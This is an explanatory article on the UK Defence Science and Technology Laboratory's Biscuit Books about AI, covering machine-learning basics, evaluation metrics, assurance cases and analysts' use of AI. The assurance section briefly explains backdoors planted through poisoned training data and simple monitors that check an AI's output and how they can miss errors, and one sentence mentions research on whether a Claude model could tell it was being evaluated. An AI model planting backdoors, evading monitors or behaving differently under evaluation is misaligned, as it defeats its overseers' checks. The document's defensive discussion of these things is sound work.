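# Dstl's Biscuit Books on artificial intelligence

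## What the Biscuit Books are, and the first one on machine learning (2019)

The Biscuit Books are short, free guides to scientific subjects. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the research agency of the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD), has published them since 2019. Dstl does defence and security research, much of it jointly with companies, universities and allied nations. Its work on artificial intelligence (AI) includes military decision-making, autonomous platforms, network defence, logistics and policing. By 2019 it had grouped that work under one name, the AI Lab, partly to give outsiders a single point of contact.

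The series is named for how Dstl hopes people will read it, in small chunks over a cup of tea and a biscuit, and each book is designed to avoid much technical detail. The books are for the people Dstl works with, inside and outside the MOD. They are also partly promotional, as Dstl hopes that readers who have grasped the concepts will come and talk about working together. Dstl recommends the series to anyone unsure where to start on *AI and data science*, a web page about its capabilities. The books are guidance, and nobody in the MOD has to follow them.

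Four of the Biscuit Books deal with AI. Dstl opened the series with *AI, data science and machine learning* on 23 July 2019. *Building Blocks for AI and Autonomy*, a framework for thinking about whole systems, followed on 23 October 2020. *Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, on how to judge whether such systems deserve trust, came out on 12 October 2021, and *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* came out on 26 July 2023. *Crumbs! Understanding Data* (2021) is closely related. Other volumes have little to do with AI, including *Unfogging the Future*, on how to think about the future, and *Climate change and defence*.

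Mercedes Torres Torres of the University of Nottingham wrote *The Dstl Biscuit Book* (2019) with Glen Hart and Toni Emery of Dstl. It draws on an *AI Micropedia* by Torres Torres. In just under forty pages, it explains the common terms and is meant to help the reader tell fact from hype.

### Three terms and a misquoted study

The first Biscuit Book acknowledges that AI and data science have no agreed definitions, then offers simple ones. It defines AI as the theories and techniques that let computers do tasks that normally need human or biological intelligence. Data science combines statistics, mathematics, computer science and subject knowledge to draw insights from data. Machine learning aims to let computers learn and improve without explicit programming.

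These definitions overlap because they describe different kinds of thing. AI is about doing a task intelligently and data science is about finding something out, while machine learning is a method used in both. A set of hand-written rules that gives advice counts as AI even though it involves no learning, and a bar chart of engine faults is data science without AI. A supplier can therefore properly deliver machine learning to a customer who asked for AI. But the customer learns little about a product from the definition of AI, because it classifies systems by the task they perform. An old rule-based adviser and a modern neural network both count as AI, although they fail in quite different ways.

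To show how loosely people use the terms, Torres Torres and colleagues cite "a recent study" of more than 2,800 European start-ups claiming to use AI, and write that only 40% actually did. They don't name the study, but it appears to be *The State of AI 2019* (2019), a report by the London venture capital firm MMC Ventures. They have its finding the wrong way round, since most of the companies did use AI. *One in 12 new European startups is an AI company* (2019), a BusinessCloud news story from the day the report came out, says that 40% of the 2,830 companies showed *little evidence* of AI. HEC Paris, a business school, reports that 1,580 of the 2,830 (56%) fitted the researchers' definition. That leaves 44% that did not, so the much-repeated 40% is presumably a loose rounding.

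A difference in definitions doesn't explain the reversal, since the definition MMC's researchers applied, as HEC Paris quotes it, is almost word for word Dstl's own. Not all the start-ups had called themselves AI companies, either. The Quint, relaying a report in Forbes, noted that third-party websites had often applied the label. Although the book's figure is wrong, its broader point holds, because four mislabelled companies in ten is still a lot.

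### Two mice and four ways of learning

Until the late 1990s most AI was what is now called symbolic AI. A programmer supplies statements and a logic for combining them, so that from "A is within B" and "B is within C" a program can infer that A is within C. The approach suits subjects with a firm structure, and the book's example is an army, in which a division consists of brigades. It works badly for a category like birds. Most people picture a small feathered thing that flies and tweets but can still accept that an ostrich is a bird, which is difficult for a program that runs on strict definitions.

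Torres Torres and colleagues explain the alternative with two robot mice in a maze. One has a set of rules for exploring the maze and finding a reward, all of which a person had to work out. It does well until it meets something its programmer didn't think of, such as a new type of obstacle, and then gets stuck. The other mouse starts with no rules. It is lost for quite a few runs and then gradually learns to reach the reward, but nothing in its robot brain looks like a rule a person would write.

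The comparison works, but it slightly favours the learner. A mouse that has practised only in mazes with straight corridors may get just as stuck at its first curve, because what it can handle depends on the choice of practice mazes instead of the programmer's rules. Only towards the end does the book warn that a model cannot learn something without enough examples of it.

They list four ways for a machine to learn:

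- In supervised learning, people label the examples. They mark some pictures as cats and others as not cats, and the model learns a function that leads from picture to label. The authors rate this the most accurate approach. It is also expensive, above all when only experts can do the labelling.
- In unsupervised learning there are no labels, and the machine looks for groups of similar items. It may turn up patterns that nobody had thought to look for, such as activity on one day that tends to precede certain crimes on the next.
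- Semi-supervised learning uses a few labelled examples alongside many unlabelled ones. That explanation is not in the book, where the term appears in the list and then drops out of sight.
- In reinforcement learning, a program makes a series of small decisions, receives a reward for each, and tries to collect as much reward as it can. Games suit it well because they come with a score. The learning mouse belongs here, though the authors don't make the connection.

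Most of the progress described in the 2019 Biscuit Book came from artificial neural networks. These consist of layers of nodes, and each connection between nodes has a weight. To teach a network to recognise a happy face, its builders show it many happy, sad and neutral faces, and the weights change a little with each one until a happy face reliably produces the answer "happy". Deep learning uses many such layers. In a network that recognises vehicles, the early layers pick out lines from the raw pixels, later ones combine lines into circles and rectangles, and the last ones respond to types of vehicle. What the network has learned is spread across its weights, so nobody can simply read it off.

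### What the book teaches about data

The authors want builders to split their data into three sets, whichever method the builders choose. The model learns from the training set. Its builders then try it on the validation set, improve it, and use the results to judge when further training has stopped helping. Finally, they run it on the test set, whose examples are new to the model, and compare its predictions with the right answers. No example may appear in more than one set. The authors compare breaking this rule to finding a question from the mock paper in the real exam.

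The 2019 Biscuit Book illustrates the purpose of validation with a model that learns from pictures of tanks and may become sensitive to green things in general. The book treats this as over-fitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training examples, and says that the validation set can help to correct it. This works only if the validation set contains green things that aren't tanks, or tanks that aren't green. If the training, validation and test sets are all drawn at random from one collection of photographs, they share its bias, and the model will pass validation and testing and then fail in a desert. Separate sets guard against memorising but not against an unrepresentative collection, which is the larger worry for a military buyer because its next war may look nothing like the archive.

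The 2019 Biscuit Book is frank and funny about the problems of working with data. Owners refuse to hand it over, the documentation is poor, or there is plenty of data but too little of the kind needed. A near infra-red sensor makes vegetation stand out and other objects less prominent, and the person who recorded "vehicles" may have meant something different by the word. An outlier may be a measuring error, which can be deleted, or a sign that the data set is skewed, in which case deleting it removes part of the evidence. The book repeats the saying that data preparation takes up 80% of a project's time, and adds that nobody ever attributes it. It recommends shortcuts only "for projects you don't want to succeed". It also advises against machine learning where data is scarce, since classic statistics may work better.

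The book's most serious example is a recruitment tool. In 2014 a company built a system to filter CVs, partly to remove bias, and trained it on ten years of its own hiring data. That hiring had been biased, so the system learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's" and rejected graduates of two all-women's colleges. In a narrow sense the system had not malfunctioned, because it had accurately reproduced the pattern in its training data.

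### The worked example and its error

The 2019 book explains how a customer can find out whether a model is any good. Its example is a model that sorts people into male and female, perhaps from photographs, with "male" as the positive class. A confusion matrix compares the model's answers with the truth.

| | Actually male | Actually female |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers "male" | 7 true positives (TP) | 5 false positives (FP) |
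| Model answers "female" | 4 false negatives (FN) | true negatives (TN), no number given |

Precision is the share of the model's "male" answers that are right: TP ÷ (TP + FP) = 7 ÷ 12 = 0.583. Recall is the share of the actual males that the model finds: TP ÷ (TP + FN) = 7 ÷ 11 = 0.636. The F1 score is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum. The book gives only the formula, but the result is 0.609. A perfect model would score 1 on all three measures, and the book's authors "wouldn't advise buying this solution".

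They also define accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, but calculating it here would require the number of true negatives. If there were 84, the model would have classified 91 of 100 photographs correctly. A supplier could then truthfully advertise 91% accuracy, even though the model misses more than a third of the men and is wrong five times in twelve when it labels a photograph "male". Buyers therefore have good reason to ask for precision and recall as well.

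The book then wrongly says that recall is "more restrictive than precision" because it penalises false positives. Its own formula for recall does not include them. If the number of women whom the model takes for men rises from 5 to 500, recall stays at 0.636 while precision falls from 0.583 to 7 ÷ 507, or about 0.014. A model that answers "male" to every photograph has perfect recall. The College of Policing's *Appendix 1*, guidance for police on the same measures, correctly describes recall as finding all the relevant items and precision as picking out only those.

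The slip could matter to a reader because false negatives and false positives have different consequences. If a tank detector gives a false negative, it has missed a tank, while a false positive may lead someone to fire a missile at a tractor. An officer who wanted few false alarms and trusted the book's sentence would ask the supplier for high recall, and might receive a detector that often reports tanks that aren't there.

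### The 2025 web edition

In 2025 Dstl turned the book into a set of pages on GOV.UK, the government's website. The change log, Dstl's *Updates* (2025), has nine entries, one for each section. The pages were very largely the 2019 text in a new house style. The editors broke run-on lists into bullet points, shortened "machine learning" to "ML" and changed number words into figures, so the maze example now has "2 robot mice". The name of Data, the android in *Star Trek*, also lost its capital letter.

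Dstl's *Introduction* repeats the reversed start-up figure and, six years later, still credits it to "a recent study". Dstl's *Measuring success* repeats the mistaken sentence about recall.

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, have no section of their own. Dstl's *Machine learning* lists text generation among the problems that the field is only "starting to" explore, and the chatbots in its introduction are the kind that filter customers' queries for IKEA before a human takes over. The four kinds of learning also leave out self-supervised learning, the usual way of training a language model, in which the model practises predicting the next word of existing text, so that the text supplies its own labels. Some of this gap goes back to the original, where the list of 31 machine-learning methods, acknowledged to be incomplete, does not include the transformer, the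 2017 network design on which language models rest.

The UK Government's *Artificial Intelligence Playbook*, a general guide for public bodies, has sections on generative AI and on agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves). A newcomer would now do better to start there and use the Biscuit Book for its chapters on data.

### Two claims that have aged

Torres Torres and colleagues divide AI into two categories. Narrow intelligence performs one main task. General intelligence can perform many, is aware of what it is doing, and can teach itself and adapt. They wrote that all existing systems were narrow and that general intelligence was found only in fictional characters such as HAL and R2-D2. That was a fair description in 2019. Dstl's *Artificial intelligence*, from the 2025 edition, repeats the claim that all existing systems are narrow, with Amazon's Alexa as the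 example, but this is no longer true. Instead of performing one main task, a single language model now writes software, translates, proves theorems and interprets photographs.

Such a model doesn't fit the book's other category, general intelligence, very well either, because the definition ties breadth to self-awareness. Machines now have the breadth, but no one has settled whether they are self-aware. Researchers have begun to study that by experiment, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists among its publications a 2025 paper by Jack Lindsey, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Buyers have a more practical problem, which is that the book's advice on testing assumes a system with one job. It is very hard to draw up a confusion matrix for an "assistant to a staff officer", whereas it is easy for a system that tells men from women.

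The book's second claim is that "the big problem with machine learning is that nobody knows what it's doing!" The authors mean that people understand the general principles of neural networks but not what a particular network is doing in detail, so they can't help fix it when it goes wrong and struggle to make sense of its answers. This hardly matters for a program that looks for pictures of kittens, but it matters a great deal for one that controls an aircraft, for which the authors prefer symbolic AI and conventional programming, whose workings people can inspect. Research into "explainable AI" could at best show which pixels had led a machine to call a dog a dog. Dstl's *Limitations* kept the whole passage in 2025.

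Part of the claim was overstated from the start. The builders of the tank detector can discover its bias towards green things, and correct it with better pictures, without understanding any of the network's weights. But the claim has held up surprisingly well as a description of the inside of a network. Anthropic opens its interpretability research page, which has entries up to December 2025, by saying that "nobody really knows" how large language models work internally. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a long review by many researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and elsewhere, covers the unsolved problems in working out what a network's parts compute.

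The remark about pixels has dated. Researchers now get useful information out of a network without fully explaining it, and some have made that their aim. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda said his team had turned to safety problems in current models that it could test its methods on. One influence was Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being evaluated. Other researchers try to get the information out in words. A December 2025 entry on Anthropic's page covers "Activation Oracles", a project that trains language models to answer questions in ordinary language about their own activations, the numbers a network computes as it works.

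People now know something of what machine learning is doing, but that knowledge alone is not yet enough to justify letting it fly an aircraft. Engineers who cannot tell how a model works can still collect evidence about how it behaves, and Dstl took up that approach in its 2021 volume.

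## The 2020 and 2021 books: planning an AI project and assuring the result

The first Biscuit Book deals mostly with a single model and its data. Dstl's next two AI volumes cover what surrounds the model. *Building Blocks for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2020) is for people planning a project, and the 2021 volume is for people who must decide whether to trust the result.

### Nine blocks and a smouldering aircraft

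The 2020 book opens with the complaint that people see a compelling demonstration of AI, assume that it will quickly be useful in their own work, and then look at the technology "in isolation". They forget about data rights, legal advice or user training, and the benefit never arrives. Dstl's mock acronym for such an oversight is OSINTOT, short for "Oh sugar, I never thought of that". People say it at the end of a project, when their multi-million-pound aircraft is already wrecked and they remember what they should have done.

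To prevent OSINTOTs, Dstl offers nine building blocks in three groups.

| Group | Block | What the planners have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Core elements | Data | Whether usable data exists, and whether they may use it |
| | Algorithms | Whether the method suits the task and copes with errors in its input |
| | Platform | Which hardware and software will develop the AI, and which will run it |
| | Integration | How it will work with people and with other systems |
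| Critical factors | Advantage | What benefit they expect, at what cost, and how to protect it |
| | Consent | Whether law, ethics, policy and partners allow it |
| | Confidence | Whether it will be safe, trusted and resilient |
| Enablers | Enterprise | How the organisation will buy, govern and maintain it |
| | Expertise | Where the skills will come from |

Each block comes with questions. Under platform, one of the core elements, Dstl asks about the route from development to deployment. A model that works on a laboratory's computers may be impossible to deploy on a vehicle, and Dstl suspects that many people think of this too late. Under consent, planners must consider the ethics of pursuing a capability "and equally the ethics of not". For a machine that clears mines, the alternative may be to send soldiers. Under enterprise, Dstl asks whether and how the AI will learn from experience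 once it is in service. If it does learn, the system in use a year later will differ slightly from the one that was approved.

The blocks are most useful where their requirements conflict. The best-performing algorithm may need more labelled data than the project can obtain, or more computing power than a drone can carry. It may also be unsuitable if users must know why the system reached a decision. A team that looks only at the technology tends to discover these conflicts one at a time.

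The 2020 book has more than a hundred questions and very few answers. Dstl says that the blocks don't specify how to do anything and that readers will need experts for each. The book doesn't rank the questions, so a planner with little time can't tell which ones could stop the project. The complaint rests on the experience of teams working on MOD-funded research, but the book describes no actual project that failed because a block was missing. It works well as an agenda for a first meeting. It "does not represent departmental or government policy", unlike Joint Service Publication 936, the directive on AI that the MOD issued in 2024.

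It also contains the definition of autonomy that Dstl used again in 2021. Autonomy is the characteristic of a system that uses AI to determine its own course of action by making its own decisions. An autonomous system may be physical, like a self-driving car, or virtual, like an email spam filter. This definition is very broad, because Dstl counts hand-written rules as AI. Read literally, it covers a filter that blocks every message containing the word "lottery". In 2021 Dstl added that autonomous systems, unlike highly automated ones, can respond to situations that nobody anticipated. This addition excludes the lottery filter, and the ability it describes is what makes autonomous systems hard to trust.

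The 2020 book includes the question "Do we understand what level of assurance is required?" under confidence. Dstl published a separate book on assurance in 2021.

### Confidence without a guarantee

Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021) defines assurance as a compelling case, rather than a guarantee, that a system or algorithm is trustworthy. An assurance case, often called a safety case, sets out the argument and evidence so that a decision-maker can judge how much confidence the system deserves. Without one, an organisation may use a system before it is safe, or wait too long and lose the benefit.

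Some of the evidence concerns process, meaning how the developers worked. They need good procedures and proof that they followed them, and a supplier's track record counts for a little. Other evidence concerns the product itself, and much of it comes from test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV):

- A test checks one specific function and ends in a pass or a fail.
- An evaluation combines several tests with experimental use to reach an overall judgement.
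- Verification compares the system with its specification, to find out whether the developers built the thing right.
- Validation compares it with what the user needs, to find out whether they built the right thing.

A detector that finds tanks in daylight exactly as specified passes verification. It fails validation if the crew fights at night.

Dstl wants evidence against the system as well as for it. Testers should try to make it misbehave, and if they find no problems at all, they probably haven't looked hard enough. This is good advice for a buyer, because the supplier has every reason to collect only favourable evidence.

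### Two calculations that are not in the book

Dstl links the amount of assurance a system needs to its risk, which combines the likelihood of a failure with its consequences. Exposure to that risk grows with the number of systems and the time they run. The book shows this in a chart without numbers. The two calculations below are illustrations and do not come from the book.

Suppose a vehicle's AI fails once every 100,000 hours on average. An army that runs 1,000 vehicles for 1,000 hours each should expect 10 failures over the total of 1,000,000 hours. A trial of 3 vehicles for 100 hours each totals only 300 hours, with 0.003 expected failures. The trial is much less dangerous, as Dstl says, but it is also very weak evidence about the fleet, because it would almost certainly have had no failures even if the AI failed ten times as often.

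The second calculation estimates how many tests a buyer needs to be 95% confident that a system fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 uses. If it failed in exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of getting through *n* independent tests without a failure would be 0.9999 to the power *n*. That chance drops to 5% when *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9999, which is about 30,000. The buyer therefore needs about 30,000 tests if none fail, or about 47,000 if one does. The tests also have to resemble real use. Dstl advises retesting after every change to the data, algorithm or hardware, so the buyer may have to start the count again after an update.

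Earlier in 2021, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), of the London firm Adelard, had delivered 135 pages of templates for safety cases under a Dstl contract. An appendix uses similar arithmetic to show how many failure-free miles an autonomous vehicle must drive to support a claim with 95% confidence. The number falls sharply, perhaps to a feasible level, if there is already good reason to think the vehicle reliable. A buyer who has the evidence about components and development can therefore justify a shorter trial.

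### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Dstl arranges assurance in layers. Requirements, computing hardware and data all affect the algorithm. Integration makes the algorithm part of a system, which then interacts with other systems in a "system-of-systems". Legal and ethical duties apply throughout.

Problems can start in any layer. The computer on a vehicle may store numbers less precisely than the one that trained the model. The vehicle may correctly decide to turn, but too late to avoid hitting a tree. Two systems that work well separately may behave badly together, and then it is unclear which owner should change their system. Adversaries can also attack every layer. By altering a small amount of training data, an attacker can plant a backdoor, which changes the model's behaviour only in circumstances the attacker has chosen. Dstl recommends using trustworthy data sources and "red teams",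 people who deliberately try to break the system.

Machine learning differs most from ordinary software in its requirements. In conventional software, engineers divide a broad requirement into smaller ones until each corresponds to some code and a test. "Stop for pedestrians" might lead to a braking distance, then to a function that calculates it, and an auditor can follow the chain in either direction. With machine learning, developers supply labelled pictures instead of writing a function to recognise pedestrians, so the pictures define part of the requirement. If none of them shows a person in a wheelchair, the requirement has a gap that isn't visible in any document. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, engineers may be able to trace a requirement only to an entire neural network or a broad set of training data. A failed test is also harder to act on, because there is no faulty line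 of code to correct.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), sets out a University of York method for turning what a vehicle must do into requirements that testers can measure in the model. In one example, a car must identify pedestrians in their correct positions when it is 50 metres from a crossing. The box that the model draws around each pedestrian may therefore be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest one that would hold the whole person. Meeting this limit doesn't show whether the training pictures include the right variety of people, so AMLAS has separate requirements for the data.

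### Three principles and four domains

Dstl gives three principles for assuring an algorithm. The first is to understand what the system needs from it. It may be easier to list what must never happen than everything that is allowed. The second is to relate those needs to how the developers build the algorithm, including the loss function, which scores errors during training. This function should penalise mistaking a stop sign for a 50 mph sign more heavily than a harmless error. Third, the developers must show that the implementation is appropriate, usually by testing. For the most critical algorithms, an independent team should do the testing with independent data.

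Nearly everything depends on the word "appropriate", and Dstl admits that deciding what it means for a particular algorithm is still a big challenge. To help with one part of the problem, the choice of tests, Dstl sorts inputs into four domains:

- The input domain is everything that the software can accept, including a great deal of nonsense.
- The operational domain is what the algorithm should expect to receive in use.
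- The failure domain is what it may receive when something else breaks, such as a camera.
- The adversarial domain is what it may receive from an attacker.

The book credits these domains to a survey by Rob Ashmore of Dstl and two colleagues at York, *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019), but the survey draws the boundaries differently. It makes the failure and adversarial domains parts of the input domain, while Dstl's book places both inside the operational domain. In the survey, a fly on the lens belongs to the operational domain and a cracked lens to the failure domain. The difference could matter in a contract, because a supplier who promises to test "the operational domain" must test cracked lenses and attacks under Dstl's definition but not under the survey's. The survey's version is safer to use because good results in ordinary conditions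 can't hide a lack of testing in the failure and adversarial domains.

Testers cannot try every possible input. In one of the survey's examples, a model accepts grey-scale pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel. That allows 256 to the power 65,536 different pictures, a number with nearly 158,000 digits. Testers must therefore choose which inputs to test, and Dstl warns that inputs spread evenly in a mathematical sense may still miss conditions that matter, such as types of weather.

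A system's performance can also depend on where it is used. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a traffic-light detector trained on pictures from Germany, the United States and Brazil. Its average precision, a score with a maximum of 1, was 0.85 on a German test set, 0.55 on a Brazilian one and 0.51 on an American one. A buyer who saw only the German result would have greatly overestimated how well the detector would work in San Diego.

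### A simple monitor

If engineers can't get enough confidence in the algorithm alone, Dstl suggests adding a simpler, conventional monitor. The monitor checks the algorithm's output and replaces any that fails the check with a default value, perhaps for just long enough to bring the vehicle to a safe stop. Because ordinary engineering methods can assure the monitor, the AI needs less assurance, but it still needs some because a vehicle that keeps stopping isn't very useful. Stopping can also be unsafe, for example on a level crossing, as Dstl notes elsewhere in the book.

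Bloomfield and colleagues develop this idea in much more detail. They describe guards that check the environment, the model's internal health and its behaviour, and in their main example they keep AI out of the guards so that engineers can verify them. They also explain that a monitor may fail to detect a wrong answer that lies within the permitted range, and that a monitor that relies on the same input as the model may fail along with it.

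Using several sensors helps only if they fail independently. In the Adelard report, five independent sensors that each find 90% of objects would together find 99.1% by majority vote. But all five may miss an object that was absent from their training data. Dstl likewise tells readers to check redundant systems for shared training data.

### Unpredictable, yet more predictable than people

Dstl contradicts itself on predictability in the 2021 book. Near the start, it explains that the behaviour of autonomous systems can sometimes be unpredictable, which is why assurance is hard. In the chapter on systems-of-systems, Dstl says autonomous systems "tend to be much more predictable than humans". It offers no evidence for the comparison and doesn't mention the earlier statement.

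The two statements can both be true if "predictable" has two meanings. A fixed model is more consistent than a human driver, because it generally gives the same answer to the same input, while a driver may react differently when tired. But the model's builders may be unable to predict what it will do with a new input, and a small change to a picture can alter its answer completely. This second sense matters more for a safety case, which has to address situations that nobody has tested. Consistency does make a fault easier to reproduce and investigate once someone has found it, though a system that keeps learning in service loses some of that advantage.

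### How much is enough?

Dstl ended by asking what level of assurance is proportionate to a given level of risk, "or, how much is enough?", and said the question was unanswered. AI had no established good practice, so developers had to argue each case separately. Where they couldn't do so convincingly, Dstl advised them to build safety controls from non-AI technology.

The fuller methods of the time don't settle the matter either. Ashmore and colleagues list 35 open challenges, and write that it is impossible to define how much of a model's possible behaviour tests should cover, because nobody has shown what a given level of coverage is worth. Hawkins and colleagues rely on experts or regulators to set the acceptable level of risk. The Adelard team considers a system acceptably safe when it meets its safety requirements well enough for the responsible people to sign it off under defence policy.

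This is partly appropriate, because somebody accountable has to decide how many accidents are tolerable, and engineers can't derive that from test results. But once that person has set a target, engineers can use statistics to estimate how much testing would be needed to support it. Dstl could have explained this to its readers in a paragraph.

The longer documents give more practical guidance. AMLAS has six stages and 17 activities, running from the scope of the safety case to deployment. Adelard's templates turn Dstl's advice to look for negative evidence into a method. They list "defeaters", reasons to disbelieve a claim or doubt its support, and the safety case must address each one. A defeater could be a film of the detector missing a pedestrian, or the discovery that its developers had chosen the test pictures.

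Even these methods were new and limited. Adelard's examples are a transport vehicle on fairly well-managed ground and a surveillance drone, both with only passive defences, and the templates leave out the wider ethical and legal problems of autonomous weapons. As further reading, Dstl recommends another set of objectives, published by the Safety Critical Systems Club, a professional network. In the next edition, the club still did not consider them "proven through use", although several projects had applied them (SCSC, 2022). The 2021 Biscuit Book also refers readers to AMLAS, but not to the Adelard templates that Dstl had commissioned.

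Like the first book's advice on testing, all these approaches work best for a system with one definite job. AMLAS is mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service, and its safety cases cover a given application in a given operating environment. It therefore suits a pedestrian detector well but a general-purpose language model poorly, because the language model's operational domain is anything its users type. A buyer can instead assure one use at a time, with limits on what the model may read and do, but the work accumulates with each use. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, a safety case for one machine-learning component in an emergency-braking system, reports that the AMLAS process produced 34 pieces of evidence.

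## The 2023 book: intelligence analysts working with AI

*Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* addresses the problem that a well-assured tool may still not help the person who uses it. It covers human-machine teaming, which means arranging work so that people and machines each do what they are good at. The 2020 book only touched on this, with questions about bored operators and meaningful human control. Dstl's researchers write that they enjoy automating parts of an analyst's job much more than being asked to show that the AI helped.

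### Puzzles, mysteries and a pyramid

Dstl divides intelligence problems into puzzles and mysteries, a distinction it takes from the American intelligence scholar Gregory Treverton. A puzzle has an answer that analysts can find with more information. For example, troops who want to know where the enemy will attack can look for tanks and radio transmissions. A mystery, such as what a country's foreign policy will be in ten years, has no answer to look up because it depends on choices that people haven't made yet. An analyst can only work out which events to watch, then make a prediction.

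An evaluator can eventually check the answer to a puzzle. If a mystery takes ten years to resolve, the AI will be obsolete before anyone knows whether it helped. Many real tasks combine the two, such as finding an army's tanks (a puzzle) and guessing what its general plans to do with them (closer to a mystery).

The 2023 book also criticises the data-information-knowledge-wisdom pyramid, a diagram that UK defence often uses. Data forms the bottom layer, and people are supposed to make each higher layer from the one below by processing it or adding context. Dstl doubts that data ever exists without a context, and denies that processing reliably turns it into knowledge. Its example is crime data, which depends on whether a police officer on the beat decides to record an offence or give a verbal warning. An officer who uses local knowledge to prevent a crime produces no data.

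Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but officers record half of the offences in one and a quarter in the other. A model that learns from the records will estimate twice as much crime in the first district. Cleaning the data or using more computing power won't reveal the error, because the missing offences aren't in the data. The analyst has to find out how the police made the records.

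Dstl makes a similar point about ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled pictures that has influenced image recognition since 2009. ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, a database that dates from 1985 and relied on American texts, mostly from around 1961. Dstl compares this to being blindfolded while your great-grandfather, a Kansas farmer, describes a world of mobile phones and drones. The comparison is a little unfair, because the thousand categories in the best-known version of ImageNet include the mobile phone and the iPod. But a buyer would still benefit from asking who chose a system's categories and when.

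### Four kinds of measure

To find out whether AI helps, Dstl's researchers used four kinds of measure:

- Performance: whether the answer is right, and how fast the analyst works.
- Behaviour: for example, which key words analysts use, and what share of their speech has intelligence value.
- Physiology: heart rate, and changes in the skin's heat and electrical conductivity.
- Self-report: how demanding or frustrating analysts find the task, and whether they trust the system.

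They collected these in structured experiments, which proved less useful than they had hoped. They give two main reasons. The military has few people free to take part, so the results may not reach statistical significance. And after making a decision, people rarely know what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

The shortage of people seriously limits what an experiment can detect. Suppose an experimenter compares two equal groups, one with AI and one without, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit at the usual 5% significance level. By a standard calculation, each group needs about 64 people if the AI raises scores by half a standard deviation, and about 17 if it raises them by a full standard deviation. A unit that can spare 30 analysts, or 15 per group, will therefore probably miss anything but a large benefit.

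Experimenters can partly get round this by collecting many judgements from each person and comparing people with themselves. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) used this method to collect 2,544 judgements from 32 intelligence analysts. It tested whether training helped them tell real images from AI-generated ones, but the same design would also suit a test of whether AI helps analysts.

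Dstl's other reason applies better to decisions than to analysis. A commander who attacks will never learn what would have happened if they had waited, but an experimenter can give the same file to analysts with and without AI and see roughly what the analysis would have been without it.

The book gives no sample sizes or results for any of these experiments, nor the number of analysts the team interviewed or watched at work. Readers therefore can't tell whether the experiments were disappointing because the method was unsuitable, the groups were too small, or the AI made no difference.

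### A worked workload score

Dstl recommends the NASA Task Load Index (TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland described in 1988, as a quick and rough benchmark. Analysts can fill it in before the AI is introduced and at various points afterwards. In the full version, they rate a task from 0 to 100 on six scales. Then, for each of the 15 possible pairs of scales, they choose the one that added more to their workload. The number of times they choose a scale is its weight.

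The figures below are an illustration and do not come from the book.

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Performance | 40 | 3 | 120 |
| Effort | 60 | 2 | 120 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Total | | 15 | 970 |

The score is 970 ÷ 15 = 64.7. The performance scale runs from success at 0 to failure at 100, so this analyst is fairly satisfied with the result. Some evaluators skip the weights and take a simple average, which here would be 51.7, so scores are comparable over time only if they are calculated the same way.

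If the analyst's mental demand rating falls from 80 to 50 after the AI is introduced, and everything else stays the same, the score drops by ten points, to 54.7. This could be because the AI has taken over the tedious searching or because the analyst has stopped checking its answers, and the TLX can't distinguish between the two. It also can't show whether the intelligence was right, because even its performance scale records only how well people think they did. Dstl does warn that analysts may get bored if a tool is too helpful, and may then describe their own experience inaccurately.

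### Three views of analysis

After the experiments, Dstl's team went back to studying how analysts work and found three approaches that people had mixed up, which the team calls knowledge, psychology and systems.

The knowledge approach is about where data comes from and what happens to it. A team that neglects this may spend years cleaning data and remove its meaning in the process. Psychology covers the analyst's skill, tiredness and biases. Applied badly, in Dstl's view, it replaces healthy scepticism with overwhelming self-doubt. The systems approach organises the work into standard steps, such as those of the intelligence cycle (directing, collecting, processing and disseminating). This helps prevent failures, but managers can end up putting process before people.

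Dstl wants its readers to use all three together, which is sensible. Suppose an analyst misses a convoy. The sensor had a gap in its coverage, the analyst was at the end of a night shift, and the alert went to a screen that nobody had open. An investigator who thinks only about psychology will recommend more sleep and overlook the problems with the sensor and the alert.

### When intuition deserves trust

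The book defends intuition against designers who treat it as a fault for machines to correct. It draws on naturalistic decision-making, a school of research into how people decide under pressure outside the laboratory, and especially on its model of recognition-primed decision-making. The psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues developed the model in the 1980s by studying fire commanders. They had expected the commanders to compare two options, but most considered only one. In the model, a commander recognises the situation as similar to earlier ones, and a plausible action comes to mind. The commander imagines carrying it out and goes ahead if it seems to work. If it has a flaw, the commander adjusts it, and considers another option only if that fails.

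Dstl cites a book by Klein and another by Daniel Kahneman, who spent much of his career studying the errors of intuition, but it doesn't cite their joint article, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed. They hold that skilled intuition is a form of recognition, which people can acquire only if their environment is regular enough to offer valid cues and they have long practice with quick, clear feedback. An expert's confidence is not a reliable sign that either condition holds.

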